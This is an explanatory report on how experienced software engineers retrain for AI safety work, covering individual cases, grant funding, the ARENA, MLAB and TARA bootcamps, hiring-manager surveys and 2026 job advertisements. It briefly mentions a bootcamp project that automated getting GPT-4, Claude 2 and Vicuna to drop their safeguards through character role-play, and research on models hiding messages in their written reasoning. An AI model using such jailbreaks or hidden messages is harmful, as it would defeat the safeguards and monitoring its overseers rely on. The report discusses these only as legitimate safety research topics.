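The outbreak of war between Russia and Ukraine and the developer's emigration that summer caused some of the delay. Reading was also slow because the developer's English was not yet good enough for large amounts of scientific writing. A bootcamp provided a stipend but no stable income, and the developer was still unsure afterward whether the work was a good fit.

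The developer also blamed two decisions. The first was spending too long reading theory and taking notes when practical engineering was a better match. The second was putting 453 hours, over most of a year, into a risky project that began in 2023 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. The project led to a NeurIPS workshop paper, but the developer thought the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months had not improved the results.

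A much smaller project did better. The UK AI Security Institute was paying outsiders to build evaluations, and the developer spent a few hours on each of two applications. The institute accepted both but postponed one. The developer built the other in about three weeks and earned a bounty for it. The developer valued this project more than MATS and the ARENA bootcamp, both of which took much longer.

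Richard Möhn tried alignment research for four years and then left. He had finished a computer science degree in 2014 and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he thinks that he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, and the latter seemed to matter more. He mentions only part-time work during those years, so he is a less clear example of an engineer leaving industry than Bailey or Valentine.

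Möhn began in 2016 by studying what happens when people interrupt a system that is learning by trial and error. Over the next four years he worked on a planning algorithm, hoping it would get him a job, then on software for breaking questions into smaller ones, and then studied what happens when the people supervising an AI system make mistakes. Before choosing that last subject, he wrote up 23 possible projects. He was also studying the basics of machine learning for the third time.

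Paul Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's work. When that money ran out, two funds rejected Möhn's applications. He didn't want to leave Kagoshima for family reasons and knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. He had also missed the best chances to travel and meet researchers.

In March 2020 he thought his biggest mistake had been trying to produce results and get hired before learning the basics. That December he decided that doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area and built on what he learned. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning. In 2021 he added that staying in one area would have helped him build relationships with its researchers.

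One reader suggested that Möhn could have worked as a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary company for a year or two and then moved to a safety team. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had ruled this out. He had briefly considered it after leaving alignment, but with the pandemic under way he took a software job as soon as he could.

### Time and money

| | Time | Financial support | Outcome |
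|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey | About 18 months from first grant to job offer | $79,120 for six months, then project funding | Evaluations job with the UK government |
| Valentine | About nine months from grant to MATS | $25,000 for 12 months | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Senior developer | More than two years | A grant and a bootcamp stipend | A workshop paper and a paid evaluation |
| Möhn | Four years | About $45,000 over nine months | Left the field |

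These periods cover slightly different stages. Valentine's ends when he joined a fellowship, while Bailey's includes the fellowship and a funded research project. But all four are much longer than the six weeks Ziegler spent preparing for OpenAI.

An engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand, estimates that learning and job hunting take about a year, but Bailey needed about a year and a half. The Christchurch engineer got a job at BlueDot after teaching its course at a university and mentions no earlier career in software, so the estimate is weak evidence about how long engineers from industry take.

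The engineers also received very different amounts of money. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists sums that work out to about $13,000 a month for Bailey, including tutoring and computing, and about $2,000 a month for Valentine. Möhn received $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance.

One of the fund's managers used industry pay minus 30% as a rule of thumb, which is close to what Bailey got. The fund's other retraining grants varied widely. One person got $4,524 for six months of studying machine learning, and another got $96,000 for a year.

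Timing also mattered, because the fund became more selective at the end of 2022, when it had less money to give. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard they would not have made 28% of their grants from earlier that year. Bailey and Valentine both got their money before the change.

Pay can influence these decisions without people noticing. While applying for several jobs, including one at a leading AI company, Bailey promised friends that he would give away all the extra pay if he joined such a company's safety team. He didn't think he really needed this precaution, but almost at once he became much less interested in that job. His own motives surprised him, so other engineers' explanations of their choices may also be incomplete.

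A recent interview study suggests that long, expensive moves into AI safety are common among experienced people. The researchers spoke to 18 professionals who had entered the field or were trying to. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, and seven had at some point felt they couldn't keep going. One went through eight stages of interviews and tests over eight months for a single job.

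The study gives no count of software engineers. Its participants came from technology, law, policy, healthcare, education and other fields, and many were not looking for research jobs. Most came forward after reading an earlier article by the same researchers, which may have attracted frustrated people. The study is useful for understanding the burdens of looking for work in the field, but it can't show whether engineers do better or worse than anyone else.

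### Missing knowledge, missing judgment or the wrong project

Möhn's biggest problem was lack of knowledge. He had to learn machine learning while trying to produce results with it, and kept having to start again. Bailey, by contrast, spent a while studying more mathematics than his work required. An engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team reported regularly using practical knowledge of machine learning but almost never using the theory. An engineer with limited time should probably learn to train and examine models first, then learn more mathematics as needed.

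The engineers more often mention choosing the wrong project or field. Bailey picked mentors who might accept him, then a field that bored him. Möhn changed subjects too often, and the senior developer stayed with one project too long. These choices depend on research judgment, so the cases support the sceptics.

But some of the bad choices came from a lack of information. Bailey could have asked Barnes whether AI companies cared about evaluations. The senior developer now advises starting with one- or two-month projects that experienced researchers have approved. Möhn lived far from anyone who could have told him which of his 23 ideas was worth a year of work. An engineer can make up for some missing judgment by asking people who have it, and Valentine's experience with Perez shows how much that can help.

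### Whether judgment improved

The engineers who stayed did get better at choosing work. The senior developer learned to take on smaller questions and specialised in how models might hide messages in their written reasoning. Bailey found that in evaluations he could solve problems more effectively and see how they mattered to the larger goal. He has since addressed a much broader question than how to write evaluations, which is which ones to publish. He argues that people should first ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train their models to do well on the test. They might be happy with this for a test of moral reasoning but not for one of advanced mathematics.

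Other engineers have moved closer to research after entering the field. Alex Remedios worked at Amazon and the games company Improbable, then ran a small consultancy before joining the UK AI Security Institute to work on evaluations. According to his website, *Alex Remedios*, he is now on Anthropic's fellowship, researching how to control its coding agent, Claude Code. Evan Murphy spent 11 years as an engineer at Google and startups. According to his forum profile, *Evan R. Murphy*, by early 2025 he was a technical researcher in AI security at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither says how long the move took or how he learned to choose research questions.

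None of these people compared their decisions before and after they entered the field, so the evidence that they improved is mostly their own impressions. Bailey's is especially hard to interpret because he became more confident after switching from interpretability to evaluations, and he might have had the same trouble finding a next step if he had gone back. His judgment may have improved, or he may have found problems that interested him enough to think them through.

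## What bootcamps did for software engineers

Bailey studied most of a bootcamp's curriculum on his own. Engineers at a bootcamp cover the same kind of material in a few weeks of full-time work, with teachers and other students in the room. The organisers have published detailed reports on how participants did, but these rely mostly on surveys from the start and end of each course, and none gives separate results for software engineers.

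### Redwood Research's bootcamp

Redwood Research ran its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022 with Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Redwood aimed the course at strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. The 28 participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and reading.

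Ziegler and Rahtz had learned by reproducing papers. Shlegeris instead had MLAB's participants build many small things in a carefully planned order. He thought people learned much faster this way because they found out sooner whether they had got something right.

Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job outside alignment. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job straight away, which leaves nine or ten who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, about four in ten of them got one. That is a high rate, but Redwood had picked these people from a much larger number of applicants and had then closely watched them work. It did not say how many of the four had been software engineers.

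Redwood planned about 40 places for a second round that August and expected professionals to fill about half. Callum McDougall, who attended that round, quit his job and started working on alignment full-time, although he wasn't yet ready to apply for full-time posts. He later founded ARENA.

### ARENA week by week

In *ARENA 2.0* (2023), O'Rourke and McDougall traced the curriculum of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) to MLAB, to a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, and to feedback from a first round with only five full-time participants. The course now takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organisations share. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for October and November 2026.

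Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. They need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA covers travel, accommodation and food but pays no stipend, so an engineer needs five weeks of leave or savings. On most days participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants there to help.

The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants build image-recognition networks in PyTorch and study backpropagation, which calculates how changing each parameter would change the model's error. A working programmer already knows the Python but has to get used to operations on whole arrays of numbers, which can go wrong without an error message. For example, if someone tries to add three corrections stored in a column to three predictions stored in a row, PyTorch stretches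 both into a square, which is called broadcasting. It then adds every correction to every prediction and returns nine numbers instead of three, and the program may carry on training with the wrong values. After the fifth round, one participant told ARENA that broadcasting had become more like second nature.

In the second week, participants build GPT-2 from scratch. This is the language model that Ziegler's team fine-tuned. They then study the internals of trained models. One exercise repeats published research on how a model finishes sentences such as "When Priya and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to". The answer is "Priya", and participants work out which attention heads help the model find it. They run the model on two sentences with different names, copy one head's activity from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. Programmers do something similar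 when they swap parts of a working program into a broken one to locate a fault. The linear algebra is new to them, and so is working with parts that nobody designed or documented.

The third week is on reinforcement learning. One kind of agent that participants build, a DQN, estimates the value of taking each action a in each situation s, written Q(s, a). After a move it receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′, and the training pushes its estimate towards

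r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action seems to be worth 5, the target is 5.5. But the 5 is one of the agent's own estimates, so a mistake in one estimate spreads to others. Few programmers have had to debug code whose target output keeps moving while it runs.

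Participants also implement PPO, as Ziegler did, and apply the method for training language models on human preferences. They can do this in days because somebody has already broken the work into steps and a teaching assistant can explain any step that fails.

The fourth week, on evaluations, will feel most familiar to a web developer because much of the work is calling outside services and handling their responses. Participants write a pipeline in which one language model generates test questions, use the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect library to put those questions to other models, and build an agent to carry out tasks. The harder part is deciding which danger a test should detect and whether a score means what it seems to mean. In the eighth round, some participants asked ARENA for more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including on baselines and statistical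 significance. They also found that the exercises gave less immediate feedback than those in earlier weeks.

The fifth week is for a small research project, called a capstone.

In 2023 the course also had four days on training at scale, which covered processors, splitting work between them and training across several machines. This was the closest ARENA came to the engineering that Jones said Anthropic needed. Participants gave the chapter a median of 5 out of 10 for structure, and O'Rourke and McDougall decided to move its most important parts into other chapters. The 2026 outline does not list training at scale as a subject. Engineers on the course therefore get little practice with large codebases, which some employers ask for.

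### The January 2026 round

ARENA received about 370 applications for its seventh round, which ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026. It offered places to 34 people, nine of whom could not come, and added four who had stood out in earlier rounds. Of the 29 who attended, seven had worked as software engineers for at least a year and another seven had a doctorate or were studying for one.

Before and after the course, participants rated their own skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn the material equally well on their own.

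| Subject | Average before | Average after | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

The estimates add up to 9.4 weeks for material that the course covers in four, so participants thought it had saved them more than five weeks. Most of the saving was in interpretability and reinforcement learning. An engineer who can't get five weeks off would find evaluations the easiest part to study at home.

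Other groups gave similar answers. In each round from the fourth to the eighth, the average estimate was between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks. One participant in the eighth round thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to get through the material at all, rather than getting through it faster.

At the end of the January round, four of the 29 were in a hiring process for a technical AI safety job, and one of them said this was a direct result of the course. Nearly everyone else was applying for such jobs or planned to.

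### How many participants were engineers

ARENA describes its January group as containing a large proportion of mid-career software engineers, but the seven with at least a year's experience made up only 24% of it. The figures for recent rounds are:

| Round | Participants | Experienced software engineers | Confirmed full-time AI safety positions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (September 2024) | 33 | 10 with over four years | 4 |
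| Fifth (April 2025) | 28 | 5 with over one year | 8, most of them from before the course |
| Sixth (September 2025) | 27 | 6 with over one year | 4 |
| Seventh (January 2026) | 29 | 7 with at least one year | No figure given |
| Eighth (May 2026) | 26 | 4 with over one year | 6, all of them from before the course |

Engineers made up 30% of ARENA's fourth round, 18% of its fifth and 24% of its seventh, but the first figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In the fourth round ARENA counted only people with more than four years' experience, while in the later rounds it counted anyone with more than one. By the later threshold, the fourth round's share was at least 30% and possibly far higher. The share therefore fell between the fourth and fifth rounds, but these figures can't show by how much. From the fifth round to the seventh, the number of engineers rose by one each round, which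 is too little to call a trend.

ARENA says the fall in the fifth round was not deliberate. It had highly valued applicants who could show they had already engaged seriously with AI safety, and it thinks this may have favoured people with doctorates. This preference could also disadvantage engineers whose jobs left them no time for side projects, however well they program.

ARENA's eighth round had even fewer engineers, although it received 571 applications, the most so far. Of the 26 people who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one. Only one was working as a software engineer when the course began, while eight came from AI safety jobs, fellowships or independent research. ARENA initially drew on a bootcamp for strong programmers, but at least in that round it mainly trained scientists and people already in the field.

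### What participants did next

Few of the confirmed jobs in the table can be credited to the course. In the fifth round, most of the eight people with confirmed positions had them before the course and came to ARENA to prepare, mainly for work as research scientists or doctoral students. In the eighth round, all six people with confirmed positions had their offers before they arrived. Another six were in hiring processes when that round ended, and two of them said that being at ARENA or in its office had led to this.

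A survey on the last day is also too early to record most successes. An engineer like Bailey, who took 18 months to find a job, would have appeared in ARENA's figures as still applying.

O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the second round's participants after about six months to ask whether ARENA had helped them get hired and whether they used what they had learned. ARENA does not seem to have published the results. It has mostly reported former participants' successes. All five people from the first round went on to do work that McDougall was excited about, such as collaborating with Owain Evans or joining MATS. OpenAI hired one person from the second round for an evaluations team, and another reached the last stage of interviews for a research engineer post at DeepMind. Alumni now work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but ARENA does not say how many there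 are or what they did before. One alumnus, Betley, is known to have been a software developer.

The course teaches skills that any AI company can use, so some alumni may end up working on capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. When one reader raised this about the second round, McDougall replied that ARENA had selected strongly for people who already knew about alignment. The median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety at over 70%. McDougall thought the good done by alumni who went into alignment would outweigh the harm done by those who went into capabilities, but said he would change his view if later check-ins found more than a trivial fraction in the second group.

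A participant from that round then wrote that they had a good chance of taking a capabilities job the following year. They preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had gone months without full funding. Training more people does not help much without money to employ them, and a good programmer can easily find other work.

### TARA, a part-time course

Many engineers can't leave a job or a family for five weeks. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches much of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks. Its pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person from 9:30 to 5:00 and worked in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They also studied for an average of nearly three and a half hours a week outside these sessions.

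TARA was much easier to get into than ARENA. It accepted 21 of its 46 applicants based on written applications, with no coding test or interview. Nineteen finished. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150 and got back A$165 on completing the course, which may have encouraged them to finish. The participants included full-time software engineers, students and academic researchers, but TARA did not publish the number of each.

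The low dropout rate suggests that people can get through this material without first passing a competitive coding test, although TARA left out reinforcement learning because the full ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays. Less selective admission also caused problems, as some participants felt that being paired with someone at a different level held them back. The organisers said they would consider adding a coding assessment and interviews.

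On average, TARA's participants thought they would have had a 42% chance of finishing the curriculum alone. By the time of TARA's report, one had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety work because of their projects.

TARA later reported, in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If these 15 were among the pilot's 19 graduates, the figure for all 19 lies between 47%, if none of the other four succeeded, and 68%, if all of them did. This is better evidence than anything ARENA has published about later careers, because it states how many graduates were tracked and covers a full year. But it comes from a recruitment notice, counts a fellowship the same as a job, and doesn't show how many of the nine were engineers or would have succeeded without TARA.

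The pilot cost A$18,880, or about A$900 per participant. ARENA's fourth round probably cost several thousand pounds per participant. A reader asked whether a £245,895 Open Philanthropy grant had paid for that round. If it did, and ARENA spent it all on the 33 participants, the round cost about £7,450 each. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £817,200.

Another reader doubted that an all-expenses-paid five-week course was a cheap way to find out that AI safety wasn't for you, when a weekend hackathon might do. An ARENA organiser replied that the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind, because it was highly selective and did not pay people to attend, and that a hackathon could not offer four weeks of thorough training. This is a fair defence of the course as training, but it doesn't show that the training changed anyone's career.

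TARA won't stay as cheap as its pilot, which volunteers organised in two free venues. In TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, an organiser acknowledged that the pilot might have been more than 20 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, but expected the format to be 5 to 15 times cheaper in general. The course has grown quickly: *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported about 75 participants in six cities for the first round of 2026, and the target for the second round was 12 cities, from Auckland to Delhi.

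### Selection and self-rated skill

ARENA selects for programming skill with a coding test that resembles the short algorithm puzzles software companies use in interviews, and it selects for commitment to AI safety in the rest of the process. Many of the people it selects would probably have made progress without the course. The test is a weak measure of research judgment because every puzzle has a known answer.

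Self-ratings are a poor measure of what people learned. Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that they only discovered during the course how much they didn't know. They had therefore rated themselves too highly at the start, so the survey understated their progress. Others may have rated themselves generously at the end because they had just enjoyed the five weeks.

ARENA responded by asking participants in its seventh round how accurate their first self-ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth round, most thought their ratings had been accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high. The question was sensible, but the answers are still self-assessments.

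ARENA has also interpreted the ratings inconsistently. It took the seventh round's high self-ratings at the start as a sign of an especially strong group, but suggested that the eighth round's were lower because the doctoral students were more aware of the gaps in their knowledge. Both explanations could be right, but if so, the ratings reflect modesty as well as skill, and using them to compare engineers with academics would be risky.

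The averages also don't show how engineers did. The January group's rating for interpretability rose by 3.3 points on average, which could mean that the seven engineers gained about 1.1 points each and the 22 other participants gained 4, or that the engineers gained 5 and the others about 2.8. ARENA could settle this by publishing the ratings by occupation, though seven people would still be a small sample.

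In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall proposed judging every capstone project on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. That would have been a better measure, but ARENA's reports on the fourth to eighth rounds still rely mainly on surveys and include no such scores.

No bootcamp has compared its participants with similar people who did not attend. ARENA could start by comparing its participants with the 22 people it accepted for its fifth, seventh and eighth rounds who then couldn't come. If those 22 did as well over the next two years as the people who attended, the course probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because some of them may have attended a later round or missed the course for reasons that also affected their careers, such as trouble getting a visa. It would still be more informative than asking participants to guess how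 long they would have taken alone.

### Time spent choosing research questions

The sceptics expected short courses to offer little practice at choosing research questions, and ARENA's timetable fits this. The main chance to practise is the capstone, which takes place in a single week that also includes career talks and planning. ARENA also encourages participants to replicate a published paper, and those who do so don't choose their own question.

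Eight of the 27 participants in ARENA's sixth round thought the course was too short, and one of their main reasons was that they wanted more time for capstones. Some participants in the next two rounds also asked for longer projects. ARENA has kept the course at five weeks, but in the eighth round it added a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to run a small project of their own.

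Some capstones have led to real research. After the second round, nearly half the participants continued with theirs. One group automated a way of getting models to drop their safeguards by having them play a character, and it worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna. This group had two mentors from outside the course, as did the other project O'Rourke and McDougall described, which studied a maze-solving network. Valentine had similar help in his fellowship.

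TARA spends three of its 14 weeks on projects. Its organisers have considered offering ready-made project proposals, which they think could make the results better and more useful. Engineers would probably finish with stronger work to show employers, but they would get even less practice at deciding what to work on.

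## What hiring managers have reported

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about which people they wanted and which they struggled to find. John Teichman, a team member, did all the interviews and wrote up his impressions without counting answers. Most of the conversations were about technical work. MATS places its fellows with many of these employers and raises money to train more fellows, so it has an interest in some of the conclusions.

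### Too few people to supervise newcomers

Technical organisations struggled most with a shortage of senior people who could supervise the talented juniors already entering the field. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the mentoring gets worse, and more funding doesn't quickly change that. Employers therefore look for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction.

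Limited time for supervision is a problem for the optimistic case, even if engineers learn as fast as the optimists say. Ziegler was useful within months partly because Christiano and Irving supplied the ideas. If a senior researcher has time to supervise four people, an engineer has to be a better choice than the other applicants to get one of those places, and one who will be useful in three months may lose out to someone who is useful in the first week.

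Some larger organisations had enough people to supervise new staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

Because a bad hire uses up so much supervision, employers put the most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone whose judgment they trust, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". An engineer leaving a payments company has a similar difficulty, because nobody in alignment research knows how much their former managers' praise is worth, even if it is sincere.

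A fellowship can give an engineer a referee whom employers know, as Perez was for Valentine. MATS Research proposes that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS would benefit if employers relied on these evaluations, but the idea makes sense for career changers, who often have the least other evidence to offer.

### Production work at the largest companies

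The frontier AI companies separate safety research from the work of applying its results to the models their customers use. Applying the results involves many tradeoffs. For example, a change that stops a model from giving dangerous answers is no use if it also makes the model bad at following instructions or writing code. MATS Research found that this work requires senior software skills, which people typically develop over years in industry.

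These jobs sound ideal for an experienced engineer, but the companies fill most of them from their existing engineering staff, who already know the systems and standards. Outsiders have nowhere else to practise the work. They might have a better chance if they first take an ordinary engineering job at one of the companies, though they might never move to a safety team and might spend the meantime making AI systems more powerful.

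Outsiders can apply for some of these posts directly. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* (2026) requires five years of software development, three years of testing, maintaining or launching products, and a year of software design. It lists a PhD or a publication record only as a preference, so many engineers who have never done research would qualify.

### Judgment is hard to find and hard to recognise

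MATS Research describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop, as the sceptics would have predicted.

But employers may also have trouble recognising judgment in people who have it. Interviewees said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Some engineers who appear to lack judgment may therefore have good judgment but no research that demonstrates it.

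Employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, but some also suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. If three months is too short to show whether someone can work independently, four weeks can hardly be enough. But a short trial would show whether someone can work in a particular team, and an engineer with a job could more easily get one month off than three.

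Interviewees also wanted people with more engineering skill, who could find their way around a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and decide how carefully to write code based on how long it will be used. Experienced engineers have usually done most of this. MATS Research suggests giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases so that they can practise. The sceptics expected good programmers to be easier to hire than people with good judgment. The interviews support the view that good judgment is hard to find, but they don't suggest that programmers who can handle these systems are easy to find.

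AI coding tools have made seniority more valuable. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were starting to let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers used the tools far more effectively because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the tool how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, which left a tangle that someone had to rewrite.

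Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. A senior engineer with ten years in industry is still a junior researcher, so it is unclear whether this forecast favours them.

### The 2024 interviews and the three labels

In a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024, MATS had interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It sorted technical people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez, Valentine's mentor, was the main example. Connectors use a detailed theoretical picture of the problem to come up with new research directions. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research but are best at managing people and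 projects or communicating. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, compared Amplifiers to technical program managers at software companies.

The types in demand depended on the kind of organisation:

| Where people would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
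| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The largest companies wanted Iterators because they had a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations usually formed around one founder's idea and had little use for a second person with a different idea. A member of the MATS team later recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

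Iterators had nearly always proved themselves in another field first, often as highly productive engineers, and even inexperienced iterators could help a team with many experiments to run. But nearly every role at the largest companies required very strong software skills, and MATS warned that many developers would be lost in their large codebases.

Employers who hired Iterators from outside the field also had to allow six months or more for retraining. Jones had guessed that someone who already knew the mathematics would need a few months. The two figures are fairly close, but neither comes from tracking how long a group of engineers took.

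In its 2024 study, MATS took a position on judgment between those of the optimists and the sceptics. It expected Iterators to get better at choosing experiments by running many of them and discussing them with other researchers. It expected some to improve faster than others, and thought some might never lead a team. MATS didn't estimate how many, which is the main thing the two sides disagree about.

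It is also unclear how much judgment someone needs to count as an Iterator. In 2024 MATS included beginners who worked on a question only because they had heard it was useful. It also suggested that if two applicants had the same coding test score, the faster one was the stronger Iterator.

Kidd later set a higher standard for Iterators. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, told him about a friend's worry that training so many Iterators was like training paralegals instead of lawyers. Kidd replied that an Iterator is someone with strong research taste who works within an established line of research, not just an engineer carrying out a task. He counted himself as one during his doctorate in quantum physics, because he came up with new hypotheses and ways to test them but did not invent a new kind of physics. By that standard, an engineer who can run any experiment a colleague suggests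 may still have a lot to learn before becoming an Iterator.

One reader criticised the 2024 study for a different reason, writing that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The rankings cover vacancies at organisations that already have a direction, so they don't show whether the field as a whole has enough good directions.

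Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI did more of the daily work of running experiments. MATS Research thought training people who set research agendas might already do more good than training more people to work on existing ones. Kidd was less sure that the field lacked ideas. The leading Connectors and heads of labs he talked to said they already had more ideas than they could use and needed people to carry them out.

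When a reader of the newer study asked whether the 2024 predictions had come true, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. It seemed to MATS that the three labels still worked, but that labs now wanted Iterators with exceptional taste, or people who were part Iterator and part Connector. Interviewees in 2024 had disagreed about future needs, which is a reason not to plan a career around the latest forecast.

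### An objection from Anthropic

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the 2024 ranking undervalued research engineers and managers. Research engineers had made *Scaling Monosemanticity* possible, and the team considered manager its most important open role because a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth.

One of the study's writers replied that research engineers were mostly Iterators with somewhat different technical skills, and that someone with a software background who had built their own research tools would be well prepared for the job. The writer also distinguished how much a manager matters from how many managers a team needs. One new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. If the team could not have hired them otherwise, and the manager deserves credit for half of what they produce, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The team still needs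 to find only one manager for every five to ten Iterators.

Management could be another way into the field, since many experienced software engineers have managed people. Anthropic says the manager of its interpretability team works alongside a separate research lead, who can take the lead on scientific questions. But the team had found the post hard to fill, because it wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, was good at managing people and was enthusiastic about interpretability research.

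Kidd also thinks engineers and researchers overlook such work. He told Into AI Safety that relatively few MATS alumni had become Amplifiers, although organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted them most. He suspected that researchers have the most status in the field.

### BlueDot's survey

BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, and combined their answers into profiles of the people the managers wanted to hire. The engineer in these profiles has shipped good code at a large technology company or a fast-moving startup, can turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting, and can help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. The engineer profile does not include publications or research experience.

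BlueDot describes a research lead as a recognised expert who has taken research from question to publication and asks questions that open up new directions. This profile has little in common with the first, and an engineer who fits the first perfectly could be years away from fitting this one.

Few people have five years of experience in AI safety, so the managers accepted an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. But they expected applicants to have thought seriously about the risks of AI and to be able to explain why the work mattered to them. Their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the pay at large technology companies, so they needed people with other reasons to join.

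BlueDot doesn't report how many managers wanted each quality, and it calls the profiles illustrative. It also recommends its own free 30-hour course as the way to learn about the risks, and says employers see the course as a strong sign of motivation. BlueDot and MATS agree that employers want people who can work independently, but the field is small, so they may have interviewed some of the same people.

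### What job advertisements asked for in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* described a good candidate as someone with at least five to ten years of experience building software who had also contributed to empirical AI research. By spring, Anthropic had revised the posting to say that applicants needed no research experience, explaining that engineering had become a bottleneck as the research matured.

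Anthropic had opened the job to more software engineers, and the work had also become more like ordinary software engineering. In January the first duty listed was to implement and analyse experiments. In spring it was to build and maintain the systems that researchers use to run models and examine their internals. The team had also started using its methods to check new models for safety, which came with deadlines.

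The team went further in this direction with *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, an Anthropic job advertisement for someone who can manage huge amounts of research data and give researchers secure access to the company's most advanced models. The engineer works closely with the researchers and learns about the research along the way. An engineer could pick up some judgment by watching them, but the advertisement doesn't promise a chance to choose research questions.

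Anthropic uses different criteria to hire scientists for the same team. Its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* posting describes a candidate with a strong research record in any field and some experience in interpretability. The salary range is $315,000 to $560,000, the same as the research engineer's, so Anthropic does not appear to treat engineers as junior assistants.

Anthropic's alignment team still had a research requirement in June 2026. Its job listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), also asked for some familiarity with technical safety work, but not for formal credentials. An engineer could meet these criteria with a good independent project, and the company's general advice is to put such projects at the top of a résumé.

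Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) lists previous safety research and experience of training large models as preferences rather than requirements. Yet the duties include researching new alignment methods and studying alignment failures, so the job may give an engineer more chance to do research than Anthropic's infrastructure roles do.

OpenAI's job requirements vary a good deal. For one alignment post, it looks for a PhD or equivalent research experience, along with strong skills in large machine-learning systems. For a post on the safety of AI agents, it will consider machine-learning engineers with no background in safety work, as long as they can take an ambiguous project from start to finish. For a third post, it wants hands-on experience of training, testing or debugging large models. For a fourth, on monitoring models' written reasoning, it wants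 what amounts to research judgment, the ability to turn an ambiguous question into an experiment and "follow the evidence when results are subtle or noisy". A web developer would need to learn machine learning before applying for any of the four.

Engineers who have done no research may have a better chance at METR. In one notice, METR said it was mainly hiring people to run and improve its evaluations, which depends much more on software engineering and carrying out research than on designing studies. It wants people who can trace faults in unfamiliar systems from their logs and spot bugs in transcripts, the records of what an AI system did during a test. Bailey found a role that suited him in the same kind of work.

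Job advertisements can make a role look harder to get than it is, because employers list everything they would like. Anthropic, for example, tells applicants for its alignment team that they don't need every skill listed. Advertisements can also make a role look easier to get than it is, because they don't show how many other people meet the criteria.
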